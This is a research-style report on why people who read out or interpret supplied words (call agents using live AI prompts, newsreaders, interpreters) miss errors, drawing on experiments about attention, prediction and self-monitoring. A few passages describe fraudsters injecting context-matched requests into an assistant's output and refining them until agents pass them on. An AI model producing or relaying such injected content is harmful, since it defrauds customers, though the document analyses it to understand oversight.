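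Which task a person puts first also matters. In Martin's *Reading while listening*, 27 people read a passage while listening for particular items in separate spoken sentences, such as adjectives or words about time. Listening was the main task, and people did it as well as they did without reading, except when they had to listen for particular consonants. Their reading performance fell in proportion to how well they could read without listening. If the same rule held for checking prompts and talking reduced performance by a quarter, an agent who catches 80% of errors in silence would catch 60%, and one who catches 40% would catch 30%. People on a live call will usually put the conversation first, so their checking will suffer.

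### Reading aloud while thinking of something else

In all of these experiments, people were at least trying to pay attention. But people can also read aloud with expression while thinking about something else, as parents who have read the same bedtime story many times know. *Thinking one thing, saying another* (Franklin, Mooneyham et al., 2013) tested this on 74 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students read a shortened Sherlock Holmes story one sentence at a time, half of them aloud and half silently. At 15 unpredictable moments, they answered an on-screen question about whether their minds had been wandering.

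The students reading aloud reported mind-wandering 32% of the time when asked, against 21% for the silent readers. They did about as well as the silent readers on a comprehension test (57% correct against 54%), perhaps because they spent longer on each sentence. Across both groups, though, people whose minds wandered more understood less.

Listeners could barely tell when a reader's mind was wandering. The researchers played 26 people recordings of two students, who had each reported mind-wandering half of the time, and asked whether the reader's mind was elsewhere at the moments when the students had reported on their attention. The listeners were right 52.7% of the time, slightly better than chance. Measurements of the recordings showed that readers spoke slightly louder and varied their volume less when their minds wandered. A supervisor listening in on a call would be unlikely to notice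 this, and a customer would be even less likely to.

*The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander* (Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek, 2013) found the opposite result for reading aloud. Students read one passage of popular science aloud, read another silently and listened to a third, and were asked about mind-wandering up to ten times during each. Their minds wandered 51% of the time while listening and 36% while reading silently. The rate was even lower while reading aloud, by about 10 percentage points in one group of students and 14 in the other. Students remembered the passage they listened to worst, and remembered the other two about equally well.

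Varao Sousa and colleagues have the stronger evidence. They analysed 211 people, compared each person with themselves and found the same pattern in two separate samples, whereas Franklin and colleagues compared two groups of 37. Reading aloud probably does help people stay on task, but even on the more favourable figures, readers were thinking of something else about a quarter of the time. These were students reading long texts with no audience. An agent has more reason to pay attention, because a customer might ask a question at any moment, but by the fortieth identical call of the day the agent's attention may be closer to that of the students.

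Readers whose minds have wandered also respond less to the words. In *Catching the mind in flight*, Franklin, Smallwood and Schooler (2011) timed people reading a text word by word. Readers normally take longer over long or unfamiliar words, but word length and familiarity made less difference when their minds wandered. *Eye movements during mindless reading* used eye-tracking and found that mindless readers paused longer on words and responded less to what kind of words they were. If the text turned to gibberish, such a reader might therefore well carry on for some way before noticing, and a speaker can say gibberish aloud as long as they can pronounce it.

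### Which anomalies speaking hides

Talking makes people miss more errors in the form of a sentence. It cut the detection rate for swapped words from 69% to 52% among people who knew there were errors and were looking for them. An agent who expects the assistant to be right would presumably catch fewer. Talking probably interferes less with noticing an absurdity such as "Your refund will boil the staircase", since people can still understand short sentences while talking. Agents are more likely to miss an absurdity because their minds have wandered than because they are talking.

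A fluent but irrelevant line, such as the one about trimming trees, should be harder to catch, because the agent can reject it only by remembering what the customer asked. Christoffels found that people who were talking lost most of the benefit of hearing a connected story. By that reasoning, an agent would be slower to notice that the next line belongs to another conversation while explaining something, although no one in these experiments had to find a sentence that did not belong.

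Whether speaking makes an agent miss a plausible falsehood or well-made injected content depends on what the agent knows. On Pashler's account, an agent who knows the 14-day rule cannot check the "40" against it while choosing what to say, and so may miss an error they would otherwise have caught. An agent who never learned the rule would be just as likely to pass on "40 days" after reading it in silence.

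## Why errors that fit the context pass unnoticed

An agent who knows that refunds take 14 days may still read out "40" without noticing the error. Talking while reading is part of the reason, but people also miss errors like this when they are only reading. They understand language partly by expecting what comes next, so they may not notice a wrong word if it is close enough to the one they expected.

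### Expecting the next word

Amos and Pickering (2019), in *A theory of prediction in simultaneous interpreting*, review evidence that listeners predict what they will hear. In one experiment, Altmann and Kamide tracked people's eyes as they looked at a picture of a boy, a cake, a train set, a toy car and a balloon. People began to look at the cake before the speaker named it when they heard "The boy will eat the", but not when they heard "The boy will move the", which suits all four objects.

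Another measure is the N400, a brain response recorded by electrodes on the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word is unexpected. Ito and colleagues had people read sentences such as "The student is going to the library to borrow a", followed by "book", "page", "hook" or "sofa". "Page" produced a smaller response than "sofa", although neither was the likely word. When the words came every 700 milliseconds instead of every 500, "hook" also produced a smaller response. A wrong word therefore causes less surprise if it resembles the expected one in meaning or, when the words come slowly enough, in sound.

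People don't always predict what comes next, and some of the evidence that they do is weak. A group of laboratories could not reproduce a well-known experiment that seemed to show that readers expecting "kite" are surprised by the "an" of "an airplane" before they reach the noun. People listening in a second language seem to predict meanings much as native speakers do, but to predict sounds less often. The evidence that people predict meaning is stronger, and meaning matters most to someone deciding whether a sentence is fit to say.

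### The noisy channel

Someone who hears a garbled sentence can often work out what the speaker meant. The noisy-channel account treats understanding in general this way. A listener considers the sentences that the speaker might have intended, and weighs how plausible each one is against how easily it could have turned into what the listener heard. The change might come from a slip of the tongue, a bad line or a lapse of attention. As a formula:

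P(intended | heard) ∝ P(intended) × P(heard | intended)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the prior, how likely the speaker was to mean that sentence, given what the listener knows about the world and the language. The second is the chance that the intended sentence would reach the listener in the form they heard.

Suppose an assistant speaks into a call agent's ear. In 1,000 answers about refunds, it means "fourteen days" 980 times and "forty days" 20 times. These numbers are invented.

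| | Poor line | Clear line |
|---|---|---|
| "Fourteen" that sounds like "forty" | 49 of 980 | 1 of 980 |
| "Forty" that sounds like "forty" | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Chance that an apparent "forty" was really "fourteen" | 49 in 68, or 72% | 1 in 21, or 5% |

On the poor line, an agent whose ears pick up "forty" should conclude that the assistant meant "fourteen", and may even hear "fourteen" without noticing the correction. On the clear line, the best guess is "forty". This fits the earlier finding that context helps people identify unclear words but can't override clear ones.

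The calculation recovers what the assistant meant, but what it meant may be false. If the assistant has the rule wrong and means 40, an ideal listener on a clear line will understand "forty" and have no reason, from the sound alone, to doubt it. People can therefore be good at working out what a source meant but poor at checking whether the source is right.

In *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) tested the account with speech. They played implausible sentences to hundreds of Americans and asked a question after each one. After "The mother gave the candle the daughter", for example, they asked whether the daughter received something. Taken literally, the sentence means that the candle received the daughter, so the answer is no. Two speakers recorded the sentences with and without a strong foreign accent. The accent reduced how often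 listeners took sentences of this type literally, from 53% to 30% for one speaker and from 62% to 43% for the other. The listeners seem to have expected more mistakes from a foreign speaker and so relied more on what was plausible.

Listeners were much less likely to correct "The ball kicked the girl", which they took literally at least nine times in ten, whatever the speaker's accent. Adding "to" fixes the candle sentence, while the ball sentence needs two extra words, as in "The ball was kicked by the girl". People readily correct a sentence in their heads when a small slip could explain it, but tend to accept the odd meaning when the slip would have to be larger.

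Mishearing explains little of this. Gibson and colleagues asked other people to write down the sentences, and these people made mistakes in no more than about 6% of those like the candle sentence. But the listeners were told to answer according to what they thought the speaker meant, so some of them may have noticed the error and knowingly corrected it. The experiment shows which errors people repair, but it doesn't establish how many they notice.

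In an earlier experiment by Gibson and two colleagues, people also relied more on plausibility when the other sentences they read contained many errors. If an assistant often drops small words, an agent could therefore learn to overlook its mistakes, including important ones.

### Moses and the head injury

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson reported that people tend to answer "two" when asked "How many of each type of animal did Moses take on the ark?", even when they know that the ark was Noah's. Another question of this kind is "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" Psychologists call such failures semantic illusions. They are a better model than mispronounced words for the agent who says "40 days", because every word is clear and the person has the knowledge needed to spot the mistake.

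One explanation is that people silently correct the question, as the noisy-channel account suggests. Another, known as good-enough processing, is that they often settle for a rough idea of what a sentence means and don't check each word against what they know. Moses may seem close enough to Noah because both are old men from the Bible.

*A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions* (Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson, 2023) lists some conditions that make Moses-type errors easier to detect. People notice them more often when the sentence emphasizes the incorrect word, when it is a statement rather than a question, and when the error concerns their own area of expertise. The effect of emphasis fits good-enough processing particularly well, since emphasis draws attention to the word without making the sentence less plausible. These conditions offer some hope for live assistance, because prompts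 are usually statements, experienced agents know their subject, and a designer could highlight the figure in "within 40 days". But an agent who knows the rule can't be counted on to apply it every time the screen contradicts it.

Zhang and colleagues themselves studied a more stubborn illusion. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" sounds like sensible medical advice, but it means the opposite. Just as "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban all missiles, however small, the sentence about head injuries means that we should ignore them all, however trivial. Some readers stick to the sensible reading even after the sentence structure is explained to them. Linguists call these depth-charge sentences, possibly because readers take a while to realise that something is wrong, as a depth charge sinks before it explodes.

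Zhang and colleagues asked 58 people to rate sentences from 1 to 7 for whether they made sense and were well written. The averages covered 32 sets of sentences like these:

| Sentence | Literal meaning | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored" | Sensible | 5.70 |
| "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | Absurd | 4.54 |
| "Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored" | Absurd | 3.17 |

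They then tested both halves of the formula. For the prior, they asked other people how much they agreed with the message each sentence seemed to convey. Agreement was high that head injuries should be treated, however trivial, and much lower that artificial ingredients should be given up, however harmless. Absurd sentences scored better when people agreed more strongly with their apparent message.

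Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of corruption by asking people how easily a hurried speaker might say one sentence instead of another. People thought it fairly likely that someone who meant "so trivial as to be ignored" would say "too trivial to be ignored", and less likely that someone would make the reverse slip. In a final experiment, readers gave the sensible interpretation more often for the sentences that the more likely slip would produce. The product of the two estimates predicted how often people misread each sentence, but only moderately well (a correlation of 0.38). The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet explain the role of negation, which these sentences use heavily.

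A policy line such as "No complaint is too minor to be dismissed" would probably get past many agents, but it might do little harm, since most customers would also misread it to mean that no complaint should be dismissed. The Moses kind of error is more harmful because a customer who hears "40 days" and doesn't know the rule can't correct it.

### Conversations that stop making sense

A sentence can also make sense on its own but not fit the conversation. To see whether people notice, Galantucci and Roberts had pairs of people chat by instant messenger for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times, for two minutes in total, the experimenters secretly swapped a pair's messages with those of another pair who were discussing a different cartoon. About a third of the participants didn't notice.

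Some of the swapped messages might have fitted the conversation by chance. Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, therefore replaced a single message to each person with one that could not fit. The partners met before chatting about which of six famous people, pictured in photographs, they would most like to spend a day with. In the first study, the replacement message referred to someone who wasn't in the photographs, such as "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me". In the second, the famous person was in the photographs but the message gave the sender the wrong sex, so that a man might seem to write "women like me".

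Afterwards, the participants answered general questions about the conversation. The researchers then told them that half of all participants had received a planted message, although all of them had, and offered three dollars for correctly saying whether they were in that half. After excluding 12 people whose answers looked like guesses, the researchers found that 15 of 35 (43%) had missed the absent celebrity and 11 of 33 (33%) had missed the wrong sex. The difference could easily be due to chance. In total, 26 of 68 (38%) believed they had not received a planted message.

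When the researchers showed those people a transcript and asked them to pick out the odd message, 12 of the 26 chose the right line or one within three lines of it. Presumably they could have recognised the problem earlier but had not been looking for one.

Everyone received a planted message, so the experiments give no false-alarm rate, and some of the apparent successes may reflect suspicion of psychologists. The researchers also asked only at the end, when some people may have forgotten an oddity they had noticed and dismissed. But the participants had an easier task than a call agent, because they weren't speaking and the messages stayed on the screen. Roberts and colleagues suspect that people might find incoherence harder to detect in spoken conversation, where there is no record to look back at and more pressure to stay pleasant.

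Charity towards a partner may explain part of the result. People who chat with a stranger expect some odd remarks and usually don't question them. An agent has less reason to be polite to software, but may be just as ready to assume that an odd suggestion is relevant to the call in a way that isn't obvious yet.

### Interpreters who finish the sentence

Simultaneous interpreters have a strong reason to predict what a speaker will say, since it lets them stay closer to the speaker and keep less in memory. Ghelly Chernov, a Russian interpreter and researcher, built a theory of interpreting on prediction. *Semantic aspects of psycholinguistic research in simultaneous interpretation* (Chernov, 2002) starts from the redundancy of language. Speakers repeat themselves, and each part of a message limits what can sensibly follow, so a listener can often tell where a sentence is going.

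If interpreters depend on prediction, unpredictable sentences should cause them trouble. Chernov (2004), in *Anticipation and SI*, describes an experiment that tested this. Interpreters worked from texts in which some sentences were grammatical but meaningless, and others ended contrary to what the context suggested. One meaningless sentence was about a "sour sweetness" that cried out on the ground because of its fatness. Almost all the interpreters translated "sour sweetness" and left out the rest.

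Twenty-four interpreting students in Trieste later interpreted a speech by the German chancellor Helmut Kohl from German into Italian, with that sentence and four similar ones scattered through it. None of them translated a meaningless sentence literally. They left out the whole sentence 39% of the time and part of it 40% of the time. Otherwise, they made something sensible out of its words or the surrounding speech. In the rest of the speech, they left out whole sentences only about 4% of the time.

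In the original speech, Kohl said that the murderers of the banker Alfred Herrhausen knew that people like him were the backbone of the republic. In the altered version, they knew that "the tepid circle cried". Some students restored expressions from Kohl's original ending, which was not in the recording.

Half of the students knew beforehand that the text contained meaningless sentences. These students left out fewer of the meaningless sentences than the others did (about 35% against 43%) and more often made them fit the context. The groups were small, so the difference may be chance, but the warning didn't lead these students to leave out more of the nonsense. Telling agents that an assistant sometimes makes mistakes might likewise encourage them to tidy up its output instead of stopping it.

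The omissions kept nonsense from the audience, as a safeguard should. But the students also tended to leave out numbers and sentences with difficult grammar, even though nothing was wrong with them. They were leaving out what they could not predict, whether or not it was wrong. Filtering this way would let through false statements that they expected, and might also block true ones that surprised them.

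Interpreters sometimes translate a word before the speaker has said it, when there is nothing yet to check the translation against. German often puts the verb at the end of a clause, as if an English speaker said "The judge has the thief to three years in prison sentenced". An interpreter working into English needs the verb much earlier. Hodzik and Williams (2017), as summarised by Amos and Pickering, gave such sentences to professional interpreters and to bilingual people with no interpreter training. The interpreters said the English verb before hearing the German one in 4% of sentences, and the other bilinguals did so in 2.4%. About 90% of these cases came after a context that made the verb easy to predict. Even when people waited for the verb, they translated it sooner in those contexts.

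Four percent is a small share, but it counts only the times when the interpreter said the verb before the speaker did. It misses verbs that the interpreter predicted but heard before saying, which can happen when the interpreter lags by a few seconds. It also doesn't measure how often the predictions were wrong. The result matters for live assistance because people commit to a wording earliest when they are hearing what they expect, which leaves them the least time to notice that the speaker, or the assistant, has said something different.

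### Which anomalies stand out

These experiments suggest that an anomaly is easiest to notice when it differs greatly from what the person expects and can't easily be mistaken for something sensible. The table ranks the five kinds of anomaly on this basis, from easiest to hardest to notice. The order is an inference, since no experiment described here compared all five.

| Kind of anomaly | Departure from what the agent expects | Likely outcome |
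|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Large, with no sensible reading nearby | An attentive agent notices it |
| Garbled form | Small, with an obvious sensible reading | The agent often repairs it, sometimes without noticing |
| Fluent but irrelevant | None within the sentence, but large for the conversation | A sizeable minority of agents miss it |
| Plausible but false | Small | Agents often miss it, including some who know the facts |
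| Planted text that fits the context | As small as its writer can make it | Agents miss it at least as often as an accidental falsehood |

Garbled form was the easiest kind of error to catch when ranked by how much an agent needs to know. It ranks second here because people readily repair it, as they do when shadowing. On a screen, a line full of misspellings would probably still be the first error people noticed, but a single dropped word might not be.

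Surprising words attract attention, which helps people catch gross errors. There is good evidence for this, and it agrees with the table. Unexpected words produce a larger N400, people respond more slowly to a sentence in which somebody drinks a guitar, and listeners rarely explained away "The ball kicked the girl". An agent who is paying attention will probably stop at "Your refund will boil the staircase".

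The objection fails when the error produces little surprise. "Page" surprised readers less than "sofa", and Moses on the ark surprises hardly anyone. It can also fail when the surprise fades before the person acts on it. An N400 is a brain response and doesn't show that the person noticed a problem. A wrong prediction also doesn't necessarily disrupt reading. In an experiment by Frisson and colleagues, cited by Amos and Pickering, readers who had predicted the wrong word did no worse than readers who had made no prediction. Another experiment did find an extra brain response to plausible words that people had not predicted, so the matter isn't settled. But an agent who expects "14" and reads "40" can't rely on surprise to reveal the difference.

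How surprising an error seems also depends on the agent. To an agent on their first day, "40 days" is as believable as "14 days". After a thousand refund calls, "40" may stand out, particularly if the agent has learned to look at the figure. But the same experience makes the rest of the line so predictable that the agent may barely read it.

A fraudster who has seen a company's usual replies can make injected content fit in by copying their tone and putting the request where a customer would expect instructions. The request itself is harder to disguise. Agents who have never sent anyone to a "payments partner" may pause at the phrase however smoothly it reads, whereas they can read out a wrong number of days without doing anything unusual. A clumsy fraud may therefore be easier to catch than an honest error, but a fraudster who can try several versions will keep the one that agents read out.

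## Whether a speaker can stop in time

If an agent realises that "40 days" is wrong while saying it, it is too late to keep the error from the customer. To prevent an error, a speaker has to notice it, judge it and stop talking before reaching the wrong word.

### A time budget

Let L be the lag between receiving a word and saying it. Let D be the time the person needs to recognise an anomaly, judge that it should not go out, and halt speech, counted from the moment the first faulty word arrives. If D is shorter than L, the person says nothing wrong. If D is longer, the person keeps saying faulty words for D minus L seconds. At a speaking rate of r words a second, this comes to:

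words that escape = r × (D − L)

At 2.5 words a second and an illustrative D of 1.2 seconds, a close shadower, who trails the source by about 0.25 seconds, says about two faulty words before stopping (2.5 × (1.2 − 0.25)). Someone who trails by three seconds says none and has 1.8 seconds to spare.

The 1.2 seconds is a guess, but its parts are plausible. Marslen-Wilson's listeners took about 450 milliseconds to decide that an invented word was not English. Hartsuiker and Kolk's model of how speakers monitor themselves allows 150 milliseconds for interrupting speech. That leaves 600 milliseconds for judgement, which is probably plenty to recognise gibberish but too little to check a refund rule that the agent has to recall.

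D also grows when the fault appears late in the sentence. In "To release the refund, ring our payments partner", the words "ring our" could introduce the company's own number, so the agent has no reason to object until "payments partner". By then, an agent following the output closely has already said "ring our".

Psychologists study the last step, halting, with stop-signal experiments, in which people prepare a response and occasionally get a signal to withhold it. The outcome depends on whether responding or cancelling finishes first. In *The interplay between selective and nonselective inhibition during single word production*, participants failed to hold back the word on half of the trials when the signal came after 325 milliseconds. *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition* found that people take longer to stop a spoken response than a hand movement.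 People who send written messages use their hands, but one keypress sends the whole message, so they have to catch the anomaly before pressing the key.

### How far behind people speak

*Predictors of Ear-Voice Span* (Collard and Defrancq) measured the lag at 10,864 points in 180 interpretations of speeches at the European Parliament. The lag averaged 3.03 seconds, with a median of 2.69. It was under two seconds in 29% of cases and over four seconds in 21%. The interpreters spoke about 2.4 words a second and the original speakers about 2.6, so the example's rate of 2.5 words a second is realistic.

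An interpreter's lag can vary widely within a speech. According to *A new perspective on models and theories of simultaneous interpreting*, Chernov found lags of 2.5 to 3 seconds at the start of a passage, up to six seconds towards the end of a difficult one, and sometimes as little as half a second. An interpreter whose lag averages three seconds can therefore still have too little time to check some of what is said. If checking a figure took two seconds, the lag of the interpreters in the European Parliament would have been too short 29% of the time, assuming that errors are equally likely at any lag.

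People reading aloud have much less time. Laubrock and Kliegl (2015), in *The eye-voice span during reading aloud*, recorded the eye movements and voices of 32 young Germans as they read 144 sentences from newspapers. On average, the eyes landed on a word 561 milliseconds before the voice began it, and were about 16 letters ahead. Individual readers' averages ranged from 428 to 781 milliseconds.

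The table applies the formula to these lags at 2.5 words a second. The three values of D are illustrative: 0.6 seconds for an obvious fault, 1.2 for the example above, and 3 for a fact that takes some effort to recall.

| Speaker | Lag | Words that escape if D is 0.6 seconds | If D is 1.2 seconds | If D is 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close shadower | 0.25 seconds | 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Person reading aloud | 0.56 seconds | 0.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
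| Interpreter at the median lag | 2.69 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the KTVU broadcast, the four fake names came to about a dozen words. If Campbell was reading at a typical lag and needed three seconds to recognise the joke and stop, she would have said about six words, or two names. Lack of time could explain the first name and perhaps the second, but it doesn't easily explain all four. She probably either didn't recognise the joke until the end or didn't feel free to stop.

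### What a longer lag costs

Speakers who stay further behind the source have more time to stop, but they also have to remember more. *A new perspective on models and theories of simultaneous interpreting* cites measurements by Gerver in which interpreters trailed by 5 words when the source speech ran at 95 words a minute and by 8.5 words at 164. Both lags are a little over three seconds, so the interpreters had no more time with the faster speech but had to keep more words in mind.

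Lee (2002), in *Ear Voice Span in English into Korean Simultaneous Interpretation*, estimated the effect of long lags on accuracy, using 30 recordings, mostly from live television, of eight professionals interpreting fast English speech.

| Lag on a sentence | Accuracy of that sentence | Accuracy of the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 82.6% | 60.0% |
| Over 4 seconds | 66.8% | 38.6% |

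The interpreters also tended to start late on longer sentences, which were probably harder, so the lag may not have caused all of the loss. But the drop in the next sentence fits what interpreters report about falling behind, since they have to finish one sentence while the next is arriving.

Numbers and names are especially awkward. Collard and Defrancq cite textbooks that advise interpreters to stay closer to the speaker for these, because the context gives little help in remembering them. An interpreter who follows this advice is more likely to repeat a figure accurately but has less time to question it. Interpreters may not follow it, however. *Ear–voice span in simultaneous interpreting* (2025) analysed interpretations between Polish and English at the European Parliament and found no shorter lag for numbers and names.

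Interpreters also can't use the whole lag for checking. They listen and speak at the same time for about 70% of a speech, so during most of those three seconds they are saying something else. If Pashler's queue account is right, they may have to finish choosing their outgoing words before they can decide about the incoming ones, which would make D longer.

In conversation, a lag is also heard as silence. People normally avoid such gaps by preparing an answer while the other person is still talking. TESL Ontario's *The art of conversation* describes an experiment by Bögels, Magyari and Levinson in which people answered questions such as "Which character, also called 007, appeared in the famous movies?" nearly 300 milliseconds sooner than when "007" came at the end. An agent who waits three seconds to check each prompt loses this kind of head start, and the caller may begin to wonder whether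 the line is dead. Broadcasters can avoid the awkwardness by delaying the sound after the person has spoken, but a telephone conversation leaves little room for that.

### Reading ahead on a screen

People reading aloud from a screen can see words before they say them, which could give them time to stop, but their eyes don't get far ahead of their voice. Laubrock and Kliegl found that when the gap grew large, readers looked at a word for longer, looked at it again or went back to an earlier one until the voice caught up. This is probably because readers can hold only a few unspoken words in memory at a time.

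Readers can get a longer lag by finishing the line before they start to speak. Suppose an agent silently reads "Your refund will arrive within 40 days" at four words a second, reaching "40" after 1.25 seconds and the end of the line after 1.75. Speaking at 2.5 words a second, the agent takes another two seconds to reach "40" aloud. The lag L is now 2.5 seconds instead of about half a second, which is more than enough for a D of 1.2 seconds, and the caller has waited less than two seconds for the agent to start speaking.

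The agent has to use the time for checking, and the text has to stay the same. The Chinese power company's software kept revising its drafts during the call, so an agent could approve one version and then say another. Any delay in the tool also shortens the time for checking. If an interpreter translates a word three seconds after the speaker says it, and the caption takes two seconds to arrive, the interpreter has only one second to judge the caption.

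### How speakers catch their own slips

People often interrupt and correct themselves, which might suggest that a speaker can stop a faulty word at the last moment. Nooteboom and Quené timed these corrections in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*. They had Dutch students, 27 in one experiment and 30 in another, rapidly repeat four-word tongue twisters such as "water rapper roeper wallen". The students often swapped consonants, as an English speaker might say "bood geer" for "good beer". For each corrected slip, the researchers measured the time from the start of the wrong sound to the interruption, and from the interruption to the correction.

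The students typically broke off 160 to 180 milliseconds after the wrong sound began, which is less than half a word at 2.5 words a second. The times ranged from almost zero to about a second. The correction usually followed within another 120 to 210 milliseconds, sometimes with no pause.

A speaker who stops within a few milliseconds of a slip cannot be reacting to its sound. The speaker must have detected the slip in inner speech, the words as prepared just before they are spoken. In earlier work, Nooteboom and Quené found two overlapping groups of interruptions about 500 milliseconds apart. They attribute the early group to slips detected before the sound came out and the late group to those detected afterwards.

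Yet even when speakers detected a slip early, they rarely stopped before it was heard. If they had often stopped in time, very short interruption times would be missing from the data, but the distribution of interruption times was nearly complete. Nooteboom and Quené conclude that silent repairs of sound errors are rare or don't occur, because halting speech generally takes longer than starting the wrong word. They leave open whether speakers silently repair errors of meaning more often.

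Speakers also missed many slips. In the second experiment, they corrected 73% of slips at the start of the first word and 59% at the start of the fourth. For slips in the middle of a word, the figures were 56% and 26%. These students knew which words they were supposed to say and had them on the screen half of the time.

Speakers can also keep talking after they detect an error. Nooteboom and Quené suggest that speakers often wait to interrupt themselves until they have a correction ready. An agent who doubts "40 days" but can't recall the right figure might therefore finish the sentence.

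### Hearing a word one did not say

A speaker who misses an error on the screen and in inner speech still hears it when they say it aloud. In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested how much people rely on hearing themselves. They used real-time speech exchange, a technique that makes people who are saying one word hear a different one in their own voice.

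The researchers recruited 83 Swedish speakers, mostly students, and analysed data from 78 of them. The participants took a Stroop test, in which they saw colour names printed in other colours and had to say the colour of the print. If "green" appeared in grey, for example, the right answer was "grey". They wore headphones that muffled outside sound and played back their own voices. During the test, a hidden experimenter recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green), which sound similar in Swedish. On four of the 250 trials, when the participant said one of these words, the system blocked it and played the recording of the other. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. It also appeared after four ordinary trials, when the participants almost always answered correctly.

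An obvious delay would have given the trick away, so the researchers aimed for the recorded word to start 5 to 20 milliseconds after the spoken one. Participants detected 32% of the 92 swaps within this window, even counting vague suspicions and reports they made only after the researchers revealed the trick. Very few could say with certainty what had happened. Outside the window, participants detected 35 of 63 swaps (56%).

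Participants accepted the inserted word as their own in 85% of the undetected swaps. They revealed this in several ways:

| Response after an undetected swap | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saying the word they had heard | 35 | 38.5% |
| Named the right colour, but said later that they had been correcting a mistake | 27 | 29.7% |
| Corrected themselves spontaneously | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gave no clear sign either way | 14 | 15.4% |

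Participants missed 57 of the 92 well-timed swaps (62%) and believed they had said the inserted word. Many reported or corrected a mistake they had not made.

Critics objected that the analysis understated how often people noticed a swap, because it left out all 129 trials that came after a participant's first detection. The reason given for leaving them out was that the person was by then looking for tricks. In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) report that the critics put the detection rate at 73% by ignoring the exclusions. Counting only each participant's first swap gives 38%. That is the fairest figure for live assistance, where nobody warns the agent that the next line is wrong, though an agent who has just caught one error may watch more closely for a while.

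The critics also argued that the Stroop test takes so much mental effort that people have little left for monitoring themselves. Lind and colleagues replied that the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because there is one right answer and the participant has just seen it. Both points are reasonable, and both suggest that monitoring is hard for a call agent, who has to manage a demanding conversation and often has no right answer in view.

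### Hearing oneself as a last check

Nooteboom and Quené found in earlier work that people detect their slips of sound just as often when they can't hear themselves, perhaps by feeling what their mouths are doing. Lind and colleagues found that hearing a different word can override what the speaker felt and intended. Both findings could hold if speakers can detect a slip without hearing it but trust what they hear when it conflicts with what they felt. Hearing oneself is therefore a weak safeguard, because it adds little to the detection of slips and speakers often don't notice a plausible wrong word.

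The speech exchange result doesn't transfer directly to supplied words, because the participants chose the right word themselves and then heard a wrong one. An agent who reads out "40 days" intends to say "40", says it and hears it, so comparing speech with intention reveals no error. Hearing the number also gives the agent no new information about the real rule. In this respect, the agent is worse off than the participants, who had the correct answer in recent memory and still missed most of the swaps.

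Absurd lines should be easier to catch by ear. Lind and colleagues chose two words that were both believable answers, and they expect that someone who names a picture of a cat and hears "mat" would distrust the sound. Similarly, an agent whose mind has wandered might be startled to hear themselves say "Your refund will boil the staircase."

During a live call, the customer hears the agent's words at the same moment as the agent does. An agent who hears their own mistake can therefore only correct it afterwards, for example by saying "Sorry, 14 days, not 40". A correction is often enough for a refund date if the customer is still on the line, but it is less useful once the customer has read out a card number to a fraudster.

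## Simultaneous interpreters who use machine prompts

Simultaneous interpreters are probably the existing group most similar to the users of live assistance. They have trained for years to listen and speak at once, and some now work with software that displays the numbers, names and technical terms in a speech moments after the speaker says them. When the software displays a wrong number, the interpreter has usually heard the right one, and so has a better chance of catching the error than most other people who pass on supplied words.

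### How a prompt reaches the interpreter

*Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools* (Fantinuoli and Montecchio, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain of three parts. A speech recogniser turns the speaker's voice into text, a second program picks out the items that interpreters find hard, and a display shows them to the interpreter. For technical terms, the software can add a translation from a glossary that the interpreter loaded beforehand.

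Suppose a speaker says in English that Madagascar produced 58,000 tons of nickel. An interpreter working into Italian hears the figure, starts the sentence, and looks at the screen for "58.000", which is how Italians write it. The prompt may be wrong because the recogniser picked the wrong word, the second program cut a number into pieces, or the glossary supplied a translation that doesn't suit the context.

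### Numbers without help

Unaided interpreters get surprisingly many numbers wrong. *Simultaneous interpretation of numbers and the impact of technological support* (Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq, 2018) collects the results of earlier experiments, including a 2016 experiment in which Paweł Korpal compared professionals with students at two speaking rates.

| Interpreters | Numbers wrong or missing, slow speech | Numbers wrong or missing, fast speech |
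|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Nearly 30% | 43% |
| Students | 44% | 56% |

In another experiment, with 28 professionals, the figure was about 40%. In recordings from the European Parliament, it was only about 18%, possibly because interpreters there have a colleague beside them who writes the numbers down.

Interpreters rely on prediction for much of a speech, but they can't predict from a sentence about nickel that the next figure will be 58,000. They can't paraphrase a number either, and every digit matters. The standard advice is to stop talking, write the number down and read it off the notepad, but with a machine prompt they don't have to write it down.

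### What prompts add

Desmet and colleagues tested how much an ideal tool would help. Ten interpreting students at Ghent University interpreted four speeches into Dutch, each containing 20 numbers. For the last two speeches, an experimenter displayed each number on a large screen as soon as the speaker had finished saying it. Without prompts, the students got 174 of 400 numbers wrong or left them out. With prompts, they got 54 of 400 wrong, even though the correct figure was on the screen. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the speeches without prompts came first, but practice is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

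In *Automatic speech recognition in the booth*, Defrancq and Fantinuoli gave a small group of students, all new to the technology, a live transcript with the numbers highlighted. About 4 in 100 of the numbers the software displayed were wrong (96% precision). According to Russello and Carbutto (2023), in *Enhancing numerical accuracy in simultaneous interpreting students*, these students' error rate fell from 32.3% without the transcript to 9.8% with it. The students consulted the transcript for just over half of the numbers, and Defrancq and Fantinuoli found some evidence that they relied on it too much.

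These averages reveal little about checking. Students made about 22 fewer errors per 100 numbers with the transcript. Copying every wrong number the software displayed would have caused only about four errors per 100, so a group that never checked anything could still have made far fewer errors with the transcript than without it. To learn whether interpreters catch wrong prompts, researchers have to look at those prompts separately.

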